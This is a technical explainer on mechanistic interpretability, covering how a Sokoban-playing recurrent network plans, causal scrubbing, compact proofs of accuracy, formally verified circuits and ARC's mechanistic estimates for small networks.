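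| Group | Channels | What they mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which a box will move in one direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction |
| Combined path | 29 | Future moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unknown |

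The first three groups are the 59 "path channels". Some are short-term and predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, while others are long-term and predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel holds the second move until the first is over, then passes it to a short-term channel.

Editing the box channels changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, against 82.5% for the best case of the earlier box probe. Editing the agent channels changed it in 53.2%, against 20.7% for the agent probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found a predictive representation, not a causal one, because the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The difference for the agent supports this, but the difference for boxes is within the margins of error. Editing half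 of the next-action channels, those that spread the chosen move across the whole board, worked 99.7% of the time. This is close to editing the output, so it reveals little about planning.

### Ablating only what a channel remembers

A path channel responds to the current board and carries over a plan from earlier moves. Setting the whole channel to zero would remove both kinds of information and might put the network into a state it never normally reaches. Taufeeque and colleagues removed only the long-term memory. They set a channel's earlier value to zero, recomputed its activation from the previous board alone, and then let the network continue. The other channels kept their memories.

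To illustrate the difference, suppose a unit's state is $h(t) = x(t) + \tfrac12 h(t-1)$, starting from zero, with inputs 4, 2 and 2.

| Intervention | State at step 2 | State at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Set the unit to zero at step 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Remove its memory before step 3 | 2 | 3 |

In the last row, the researcher treats the first state as 0, so the second input alone gives a state of 2. The third state is then $2 + 1 = 3$. The unit still responds normally to recent inputs, but the 4 no longer affects its state.

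In the Sokoban network, removing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%. Removing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. To check whether the drop was smaller only because fewer channels were ablated, the researchers repeated the ablation on 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the solve rate fell by 41.3%. Most of the long-term information that the network depends on is therefore in the path channels.

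The result doesn't show that the other 37 channels are unimportant, since they include the next-action channels, through which the plan reaches the output. The next-action channels can recompute the next move each time, so they lose little without their memory. The ablation also tested the channels as a group, so it can't confirm any single channel's label.

A cruder ablation showed that the plan passes from move to move mainly through each layer's hidden state. Replacing the hidden state with its mean at the start of each move left the network unable to solve any level. Doing the same to the cell state, the usual long-term store in this type of network, lowered the solve rate by only 21%.

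### Two units that carry grammatical number

Ablating one unit at a time can work well when a network has only one copy of the information it needs. Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a recurrent language model with 1,300 hidden units. To choose between "greets" and "greet" in a sentence such as "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the model has to remember that "boy" is singular while it processes "cars".

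The researchers set each unit to zero in turn. Only two of these ablations consistently reduced accuracy to about chance on the hard sentences, in which the nearest noun differed in number from the subject. Unit 776 mattered for plural subjects and unit 988 for singular ones. A dash in the table means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
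| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boy greets | 100% | – | – |

The network still handled easy sentences because other units also carried number, but only that of the most recent noun. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units. Ablating all ten together harmed performance on easy sentences significantly more than ablating random sets of ten. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time and tested only easy sentences would have found none of the units that carry number.

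The weights helped explain how the two number units keep their information. Another unit, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb. Its unusually strong connections to the number units hold their forget gates open, which preserves the stored value, and their input gates closed, which keeps out the number of any noun in between.

The Sokoban network has several channels for each direction, so ablating one would probably reveal much less. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest two reasons for the duplication. Different channels cover different time horizons. Copies in successive layers also let a plan spread several squares before each move, because a kernel can move information by only one square at a time.

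### How the plan grows

Because each path channel has a direction, the researchers could see how a plan spreads by looking at the kernels between channels. In a row of six squares with a box on square 2 and a target on square 6, the box must move right from squares 2, 3, 4 and 5. A simplified version of the "box right" channel fills in these squares as follows.

| Stage | 1 | 2 (box) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 (target) |
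|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extend, without stopping | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Extend, with stopping | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

1. **Start.** Kernels that read the board activate the channel at the box and just before the target.
2. **Extend.** One kernel spreads activation forwards, in the direction of the push, and another spreads it backwards. The two ends meet in the middle. Weaker kernels pass activation to the channels for other directions, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight.
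3. **Stop.** Without a limit, the route would run past the target and behind the box. Channels that detect targets, boxes and walls add negative values there to cancel the overflow.
4. **Choose.** Where two directions compete on one square, the short-term channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one. When the researchers set the kernels between the two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.
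5. **Prune.** A wall produces negative activation at the end of a failed route. The extension kernels spread this negative value back along the route, as they would a positive one, and so erase it.

To test the last step, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level in which the route backwards from the target runs into a wall. Normally the negative activation spreads back to an earlier junction, and the network tries another route. When they made the value at the wall positive, the network kept a route that went through the wall. They repeated the test on sharp falls in plan activation from 512 levels. Removing the negative value prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other sources of negative values in short-term channels, including competition between directions.

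### Larger boards and other networks

If this account is right, plans should die out on boards much larger than those used in training, because activation fades as it spreads. The network solved the level with the dead end at 20×20 but failed at 30×30 and 40×40, where the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. The original output stage accepts only 10×10 boards, so for these tests the researchers replaced it with a small decoder that had agreed with the original on 77.9% of moves.

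They then strengthened the kernels that maintain the hidden state, and the network solved the 40×40 level. According to the paper's main text, they multiplied the weights by 1.4. According to its appendix, the successful run used 1.2, and with 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop. The result fits the prediction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the extension kernels, because the change affected every kernel that updates the hidden state from a hidden state. Strengthening only the path channels' kernels worked less well.

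The main findings also held in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. Using an automatic labelling method, Taufeeque and colleagues found 21 to 28 box channels in each, along with similar extension kernels. Most also had the same kind of competition between directions. All of the networks have the same design and play the same game, so a different type of network might solve Sokoban in another way.

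Much of the original network remains unexplained. The researchers describe the 21 unlabelled channels as not very useful, but tested them only as part of the larger group whose ablation reduced performance by 10.5%. The clean kernel patterns are averages, and many individual kernels don't match them. The researchers also don't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and move another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

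In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' research question, without web access. The agents recovered 75.8% of the original study's 11 main findings on average, while other AI research systems recovered 6.1 to 19.2%. They did best on the probing results and had more trouble with interventions and with how plans develop, which suggests that these are the harder parts of such an investigation. They also missed that the network plans both forward and backward. The original paper may have been in the agents' training data, but if they were simply recalling it, it is surprising that they missed this finding.

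### Search, or refinement of one plan

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as producing several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this. They had found no values assigned to plans, and the thinking time a level required was only weakly related to how much work A*, a standard search program, did on it. On this view, the network keeps one plan and improves it with rules of thumb.

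Bush and colleagues had instead described the process as a search from both ends at once, with several routes growing in parallel. In their examples, the network drops a direct route that turns out to be blocked, or reassigns boxes to different targets. They chose these examples as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens. The kernels found in 2025 are stronger evidence because they show that alternative routes can exist side by side, that obstacles weaken a route, and that the stronger route suppresses the other.

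The remaining disagreement is about what counts as evaluation. By 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues were comparing the path activations to a value function, since targets strengthen a route and obstacles weaken it. But these activations don't measure a route's length, even though the training reward penalises every step. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two partly built routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. It chose the shorter one when the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was still two squares short. Normally the network builds both routes from nothing, so it completes the shorter one first and chooses it.

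The network therefore meets the 2024 definition of search if competition between partial routes counts as evaluating them. No experiment has shown that it predicts the total reward of whole plans and compares them. This gap matters because the group also claims that the network is a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. There is strong evidence that the network plans internally, but the evidence that it has learned a goal depends on treating the path activations as values.

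## Proving that an explanation accounts for a model's performance

Taufeeque and colleagues explained how the Sokoban network builds and prunes its plans. They tested the claims in their explanation separately, and did not show how much of the network's success at the game the explanation accounts for. Researchers have also tried to test a whole explanation at once, either by scrambling everything that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct, or by using the weights to prove that the network performs at least at a certain level.

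### Testing a whole hypothesis by resampling

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022. The researcher first states a hypothesis about which quantities the network computes and which component carries each one. The researcher then replaces activations in ways that should leave the network's performance unchanged if the hypothesis is right. A supposedly irrelevant component gets its activation from a random input. A component that supposedly carries some quantity gets its activation from another input on which that quantity has the same value.

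Suppose a network receives two digits and must output whether both are at least 5. We think one component passes on to later layers whether the first digit is at least 5, and another does the same for the second digit. To test this on the input (7, 8), we could replace the first component's activation with its activation on (5, 1), and the second's with its activation on (2, 6). If we are right, the output should still be yes. But suppose the components actually carry the digits, and the network outputs yes when their sum is at least 12. The replacements lower the sum from 15 to 11, so the output changes to no. Resampling only the components we consider irrelevant would not have revealed this error.

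The choice of measure matters too. The made-up network is right on 91 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. After scrubbing, it still averages 91%, because swapping digits within the same half of the range adds as many right answers as it removes. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would accept the wrong hypothesis. Comparing the scrubbed network's answers with the intact network's would expose the mistake, since the two networks agree only 84% of the time.

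### From the average case to the worst case

Causal scrubbing averages over random swaps, so a good score doesn't rule out rare failures, all of which a proof has to allow for. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which gives the unexplained parts of the network whatever values would hurt its performance most. Optimal ablation instead uses the least harmful value.

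For example, suppose the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5 points, and one unexplained component can reduce that lead by at most 2. The lead is then at least 3, so the network must answer correctly. With three such components, the worst-case lead is −1, so the proof fails even if the three never all reduce the lead by 2 on the same input.

The theorems have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(l,t)\sim D}\big[f(l, M(t))\big] \ge b,$$

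where $M(t)$ is the network's output on input $t$, $l$ is the right answer, and $D$ is the distribution of inputs. The function $f$ is 1 if the output is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the left side is the network's accuracy. A program calculates the bound $b$ from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that this program never overestimates the accuracy of any network with the same design. A mistaken explanation therefore can't produce a false guarantee, only a low one.

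Two proofs of a lower bound on a network's accuracy need no explanation of the network. A program that always outputs 0 gives a valid but useless bound, and a program that runs the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes a great deal of computation. An explanation is useful if it leads to a proof that gives a high bound with much less computation. Gross and colleagues call such a proof compact.

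### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network started from a different random initialization, and they all use the same algorithm. On average, they were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible sequences.

1. **Attend to larger numbers.** The head gives each number an attention score, which rises by about 1.236 for each step in size. Attention weights depend exponentially on these scores, so a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it.
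2. **Copy.** The head raises the output scores of the numbers it attends to.

For the sequence 10, 40, 25, 39, about 77% of the attention goes to 40 and 23% to 39, so 40 normally gets the highest output score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

The attention scores also depend slightly on each number's position. This position-dependent term is typically 0.31, a quarter of the effect of one step in size. When the researchers set it to zero, average accuracy was 99.93%, practically the same as before, so the term is irrelevant by the standards of ablation. A proof still has to bound it, because some order of the numbers might combine it with other small errors and change the answer.

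### Shorter proofs, weaker guarantees

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. They also checked the approach on 604 networks trained on lists of other lengths. The table shows average results for some of the strategies. Its last column gives the number of values a researcher would still have to measure to describe the network fully, if the structure the proof assumes is right.

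| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Values left to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with shared terms bounded separately | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 67.5% | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with the cheapest limit on the remaining attention error | 31.6% | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ |

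Brute force leaves $2^{30}$ values because it records 64 output scores for each of the $64^4$ sequences.

The cubic proof is named for the computation it needs, which grows with the cube of how many different numbers there are. It relies on the head's output being a weighted average of contributions from the four positions. If a sequence contains several different smaller numbers, replacing them all with the most harmful one can only make the model's result worse, so the proof only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes that the numbers appear in the worst order. The proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower.

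The sub-cubic proofs can't check every combination of three numbers. They use another part of the explanation, that numbers well below the largest get little attention, and assume that each of these numbers does as much harm as the worst of them. This takes a sixteenth of the cubic proof's computation but lowers the guarantee to 70.2%.

The drop to 34.9% in the fourth row comes from considering impossible combinations of values. Suppose $y$ is either 0 or 10, and one part of the network adds $y$ to a score while another subtracts it. The total is always 0. A proof that takes the worst case for each part separately uses $y = 0$ in the first and $y = 10$ in the second, and gets −10. The better proof combines most of the shared quantity's contributions before taking the worst case.

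Among proofs of one type, networks whose attention scores followed the main pattern more closely tended to have higher guarantees. This supports the idea that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, although how closely the scores followed the pattern accounted for only 41% of the variation. The operation counts also leave out the computation needed to find a proof. The sub-cubic proofs use a table that shows how far below the largest number the others must be for the network to answer correctly. They only have to check this table, but the simplest way to produce it takes longer than brute force.

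### How small errors compound

To calculate attention scores, the network in effect multiplies four matrices. The main pattern in the product gives larger numbers higher scores, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. In the network they studied most closely, Gross and colleagues removed the leading patterns and found that the remainder could change the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. Increasing a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the remainder is too small to matter.

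The hard part is proving this without multiplying the matrices. Avoiding that multiplication makes the proof compact. The table compares several ways to limit the remainder.

| Method | Limit on the change | Equivalent steps in size |
|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply the matrices, then use how far the product can stretch a vector | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Multiply the greatest stretch of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
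| Multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 | 390 |

The four remainder matrices can stretch a vector by factors of about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. The product is about 30, and comparing two scores adds a factor of $\sqrt2$, which gives 43. This worst case could occur only if each matrix sent its output exactly in the direction that the next one stretches most, which the proof cannot rule out. The last method measures each matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which takes even less computation. Its result is useless because the numbers in the task span only 63 steps.

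A better inequality can sometimes make a weak proof useful. The last number in the sequence also has a small direct effect on the output. For the same networks and explanation, one way of bounding the error in a simplified description of this effect gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0.0003%, while another gave 63.3%.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, more capable automated theorem provers would not solve the problem, because there would be no short proof to find. An alternative is to estimate what the errors typically do instead of assuming the worst, as ARC does with its mechanistic estimates. However, the remainder in this network still contained some unexplained structure. When the researchers filled the four matrices with random values of similar size, the largest change averaged 1.31, well below the actual 1.85.

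### Rival explanations of group operations

Researchers can also use proofs to compare rival explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying both.

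Earlier researchers had proposed two explanations. In one, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. In the other, each neuron sorts the rearrangements into classes, called cosets, and responds the same way to every member of a class.

Wu and colleagues found structure that both explanations had missed. In a typical case, the weights contain five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space. Each rearrangement of the objects makes the points trade places, and each neuron compares the positions of two of them. An ideal network built this way behaves the same way on all 14,400 input pairs, so a single run is enough to find the right answer's lead over the others. The proof then limits how much smaller that lead can be in the real network. For example, if the lead is 10 in the ideal network and at most 8 smaller in the real one, the real network must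 also give the right answer.

They trained 100 networks and calculated a guaranteed lower bound on the accuracy of each. The bound averaged 91.7% for the 55 networks that fitted their explanation. It was practically zero for the other 45, which brought the overall average down to 50.4%. The calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network.

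The failures helped Wu and colleagues find two ways in which networks departed from their explanation. In some networks, a vector varied between pairs of points when it should have been the same for all of them, and in others, the neurons for some pairs were missing.

The 0% bound alone doesn't show whether the coset explanation is wrong, the explanation is incomplete, or the method of proof is too crude. All the networks had the coset pattern, but the explanation didn't specify many details of the weights, and the proof had to assume the worst about each one. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic.

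A tight bound from a compact proof is strong evidence for an explanation, because the proof would not work unless the network had roughly the structure that the explanation describes. Interventions, by contrast, can appear to support an explanation that is wrong. Earlier researchers had used a series of interventions to support the coset explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network for which that explanation can't be right.

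In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) assessed four interpretability methods by standards from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity. They considered compact proofs promising because the proofs take many of these standards into account. Jaburi also worked on the group-operation proofs.

### How the pizza network doubles an angle

In the pizza method for modular addition, the network finds the midpoint between two numbers on a circle and doubles its angle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* explains how the neurons do the doubling. Let $\theta$ be the angle of the midpoint and $\gamma$ the angle of a possible answer. Each neuron has its own angle $\varphi$. It responds most strongly when $\theta$ is close to $\varphi$, and it favours answers near $2\varphi$. If the neurons' angles are spread evenly around the circle, their contributions add up to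 approximately

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}[\cos(\theta-\varphi)]\cos(\gamma-2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23\cos(2\theta-\gamma),$$

which is largest when $\gamma = 2\theta$. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under a curve, as in the usual way of approximating an integral.

This account gives a compact bound on the error. The main curve is never steeper than 2, so the widths of the rectangles limit the error for any input. For the four circles in the main network, the error can be at most 48 to 70% of the average size of the correct value. The actual error was only 3 to 5%, so the bounds were valid but more than ten times too loose. They also apply only to this step, not to the accuracy of the whole network.

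The same analysis revealed a second mechanism. Most neurons also carry a weaker signal at twice their main frequency, which helps when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza method fails. As a result, the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the network's output and the pizza formula only 86%, even though the network mainly uses the pizza method. A researcher who had only compared the formulas with the output would have chosen the wrong one.

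### Certifying a circuit over a range of inputs

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) applies a different kind of proof to circuits. It uses neural network verifiers, programs that try to prove that no input in a continuous range can produce a forbidden output. To check a circuit, the researchers place a copy of it beside the full network and use the verifier to test whether the two outputs can differ by more than a chosen tolerance $\delta$. They check two kinds of guarantee this way.

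- **Input robustness:** the circuit stays within $\delta$ of the network on every input in the range, with everything outside the circuit held at fixed values, such as zero.
- **Patching robustness:** the circuit stays within $\delta$ on certain chosen inputs when everything outside it takes the values that the network produces on any input in the range.

Patching robustness reduces the problem of choosing a replacement value because the guarantee covers a whole range of values. The search for a circuit starts with the full network and goes through its parts one by one, removing a part only if the verifier can certify what remains.

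### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Removing one part at a time can leave parts that the circuit doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues show this with a toy network with six parts and two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1. The network outputs the XOR of the six parts' values, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.

| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ XOR $b$ | $a$ XOR $b$ | 0 |

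Parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, so the whole network outputs $b$. The circuit made of parts 1, 2 and 3 also outputs $b$. If we remove part 2 from this circuit, the remaining two parts output $a$ XOR $b$, which is wrong whenever $a$ is 1. Removing only part 3 does the same, and removing only part 1 leaves an output that is always 0. Removing any one part therefore breaks the circuit, even though part 1 alone gives the right answer every time. Single ablations make parts 2 and 3 look essential when they are useless, which is the opposite of the error that occurs when backup components make important parts look useless.

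The example separates four standards of minimality, from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one single removal breaks the circuit | Parts 1 and 6 |
| Locally minimal | Every single removal breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | Part 1 |

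(For the weakest standard, Hadad and colleagues give parts 1 to 5 as their example, but that circuit also meets the second standard, since removing any one of the five changes the output.)

If adding parts to a working circuit can never break it, then removing parts one at a time leads to a subset-minimal circuit. The toy network lacks this property, because adding part 2 to part 1 makes the answer wrong. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds when a circuit has both kinds of robustness, the range used for patching includes the range of inputs, and activations from different inputs can always be combined into a state the network could produce by itself. The last condition is hard to meet, because activations in a real network are usually correlated.

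Finding the smallest circuit is harder. When the property holds, a working circuit must contain at least one part from every group whose removal breaks the full network. No working circuit can therefore be smaller than the smallest set of parts that meets this requirement for the groups found so far. In experiments on a network that classifies handwritten digits, some circuits found by removing parts one at a time were exactly this size, which proves that no smaller circuit would work.

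### Results and the size of networks

Hadad and colleagues tested input robustness on four image networks. For each circuit, they took a small batch of images, usually three, and let every input value vary slightly. Circuits consisted of single neurons in the digit network and whole filters in the others. The table compares certified circuits with ones found by checking only the images themselves. All the certified circuits hold over the whole range of variation because the search rejects any that don't.

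| Task | Parts in the network | Parts in ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that hold over the range | Parts in certified circuit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

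An ordinary search took less than a third of a second, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the range. Adding a few parts was usually enough to prevent this. For patching robustness, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation held over the range. The certified circuits were about the same size, but for the photographs they contained about 66 of the 72 filters, which hardly simplifies the network.

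These guarantees cover only small neighbourhoods of a few images. For the digits, each input value could change by up to 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this limit to 0.05, the certified circuits grew from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. A certificate also shows only that the circuit's output stays close to the network's, not what the circuit computes.

Verification is also slow. In the worst case, the time needed for an exact answer grows very quickly with the size of the network, so the researchers stopped the main search in each query after 45 seconds. The digit network has only 10,479 parameters. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to work on larger networks as verifiers improve, but acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle the most advanced models.

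## How far a 432-parameter recurrent network has been explained

Every network in *AlgZoo* is far smaller than the digit classifier that Hadad and colleagues certified. ARC released the collection in January 2026. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on one of four simple tasks. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest it has studied closely has 432, and ARC has not managed to explain it fully.

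### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has worked longest on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the correct answer is the fifth position. The network reads the numbers $x_0,\dots,x_{n-1}$ one at a time and updates its hidden state by the rule $h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{hh}h_t + W_{ih}x_t)$. A third matrix, $W_{oh}$, then turns the final state into a score for each position. With $d$ neurons and $n$ numbers, the three matrices hold $d^2 + d + nd$ weights, so a network with 16 neurons and 10 numbers has 256 + 16 + 160 = 432. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

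### Deducing accuracy from the weights

ARC would count the network as explained if someone could work out its 95.3% accuracy from the weights. ARC calls such a figure a mechanistic estimate. Unlike a compact proof, the estimate doesn't have to give a guaranteed bound, but it must not assume that tested inputs are typical of the rest.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* shows how strict this rule is. Suppose a network outputs 0 or 1 on each of $2^{20}$ possible inputs, about a million. A rough analysis of the weights predicts an average output of 0, but 100 test runs all produce 1. Anyone relying on sampling would conclude the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimator can count only the 100 outputs it has computed, so it returns $100/2^{20}$, or about 0.0001. It can return 1 only if given a reason, based on the network's structure, why the other outputs should also be 1.

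One of the two ways ARC judges these estimates is to compare their error with that of sampling for the same amount of computation. If a network's accuracy is $p$, running it on $N$ random lists gives an estimate with an average squared error of $p(1-p)/N$. For the 432-parameter network, 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.2 percentage points. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable hints about the network's structure, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Since an estimate for one network could be right by luck, ARC averages a method's error over several training runs, or over copies of one network with noise added to the weights.

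The other measure, surprise accounting, counts how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. A fact with a probability of one half adds 1 bit of surprise, and a fact with a probability of 1 in $2^{11}$ adds 11 bits. The total includes every surprising fact that the explanation relies on, plus any remaining surprise about the network's accuracy. ARC compares this total with the bits of optimisation used to select the network. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, takes 10 bits. An explanation that totals 10 bits would then be complete, while one that totals 50 would leave 40 bits of coincidence unexplained.

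### Ten parameters

The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes in detail has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC first rescales the neurons so that the input weights become +1 and −1, which leaves the network's output unchanged. Calling the neurons $p$ and $q$, we can write the update as

$$p \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x - ap + bq), \qquad q \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(-x + cp - dq),$$

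where $a$ and $d$ are between 0 and 1, and $b$ and $c$ are at least 1. Subtracting the score for the first position from the score for the second gives $\Delta = kq - mp$, where $k$ and $m$ are positive. The network is right if $\Delta$ is positive when $x_1 < x_0$ and negative when $x_1 > x_0$.

After the network reads the first number, $x_0$, neuron $p$ holds $x_0$ if it is positive, neuron $q$ holds $-x_0$ if it is negative, and the other neuron is 0. The second update produces six regions, and $\Delta$ is linear within each.

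| $x_0$ | $x_1$ | Active neurons | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below $ax_0$ | $q$ | $k(cx_0 - x_1)$ |
| Positive | Between $ax_0$ and $cx_0$ | Both | $(ma+kc)x_0 - (m+k)x_1$ |
| Positive | Above $cx_0$ | $p$ | $-m(x_1 - ax_0)$ |
| Negative | Below $bx_0$ | $q$ | $k(dx_0 - x_1)$ |
| Negative | Between $bx_0$ and $dx_0$ | Both | $(mb+kd)x_0 - (m+k)x_1$ |
| Negative | Above $dx_0$ | $p$ | $-m(x_1 - bx_0)$ |

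The network is right wherever only one neuron is active. In the top row, for example, $x_1$ is below $ax_0$, so it is also below $x_0$ and $cx_0$. The second number is therefore the smaller one, and $\Delta$ is correctly positive.

Errors can occur only where both neurons are active, which is also where the two numbers can be nearly equal. If the coefficients of $x_0$ and $x_1$ were exactly the same size, $\Delta$ would be proportional to $x_0 - x_1$ and its sign would always be right. In the trained network they agree to within about 1 part in $2^{11}$. If we plot $x_1$ against $x_0$, the line on which the network changes its answer is therefore tilted away from the line $x_0 = x_1$ by about $1/2^{12}$ of a radian. The inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, and the errors fill two thin wedges on opposite sides of it, so the error rate is

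$$\frac{2\times 2^{-12}}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{2\pi\times2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The analysis also shows how to build a perfect network by hand. Setting $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ to 1 removes the regions with two active neurons. With output weights of +1 and −1, $\Delta$ is then $2(x_0 - x_1)$ for every input.

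ARC counts the surprise in the explanation as follows.

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 regions with one active neuron | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in $2^{11}$ in the 2 other regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The third check seems unnecessary because its results follow from the sizes of the recurrent weights, so about 36 bits should be enough. ARC considers the network fully understood because training plausibly supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, much of it to make the coefficients nearly equal. But ARC did not measure the 40-bit figure, so the error rate is the better-supported part of the result.

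### Thirty-two parameters

ARC's next network has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would no longer count as a good explanation, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps and each check adds surprise. In a much deeper network, the total surprise would far exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is the most that training could have supplied.

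ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several regions with one calculation. It produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different symmetries and amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis again led to a better network, built by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

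### A running maximum in the 432-parameter network

With 16 neurons and ten steps, checking regions is out of the question, even with the help of symmetries. ARC therefore looked for neurons with simple jobs. After rescaling, it found that neurons 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. Writing $n_2$ and $n_4$ for their activations and rounding the weights to whole numbers, their updates are

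$$n_2 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 + n_4), \qquad n_4 \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - n_2 - n_4).$$

Let $m_t$ be the largest of 0 and the first $t$ numbers. After $t$ numbers, neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, $m_{t-1}$, and neuron 4 holds the latest increase, $m_t - m_{t-1}$. We can prove this by induction.

1. At the start, both neurons and the maximum are 0.
2. Suppose the claim is true after $t$ numbers. Then the two activations add up to $m_t$.
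3. At the next step, neuron 2 becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(m_t)$. This equals $m_t$, because the maximum is never negative.
4. Neuron 4 becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - m_t)$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v) = \max(u,v) - v$, this equals $m_{t+1} - m_t$, so the claim is also true after $t+1$ numbers.

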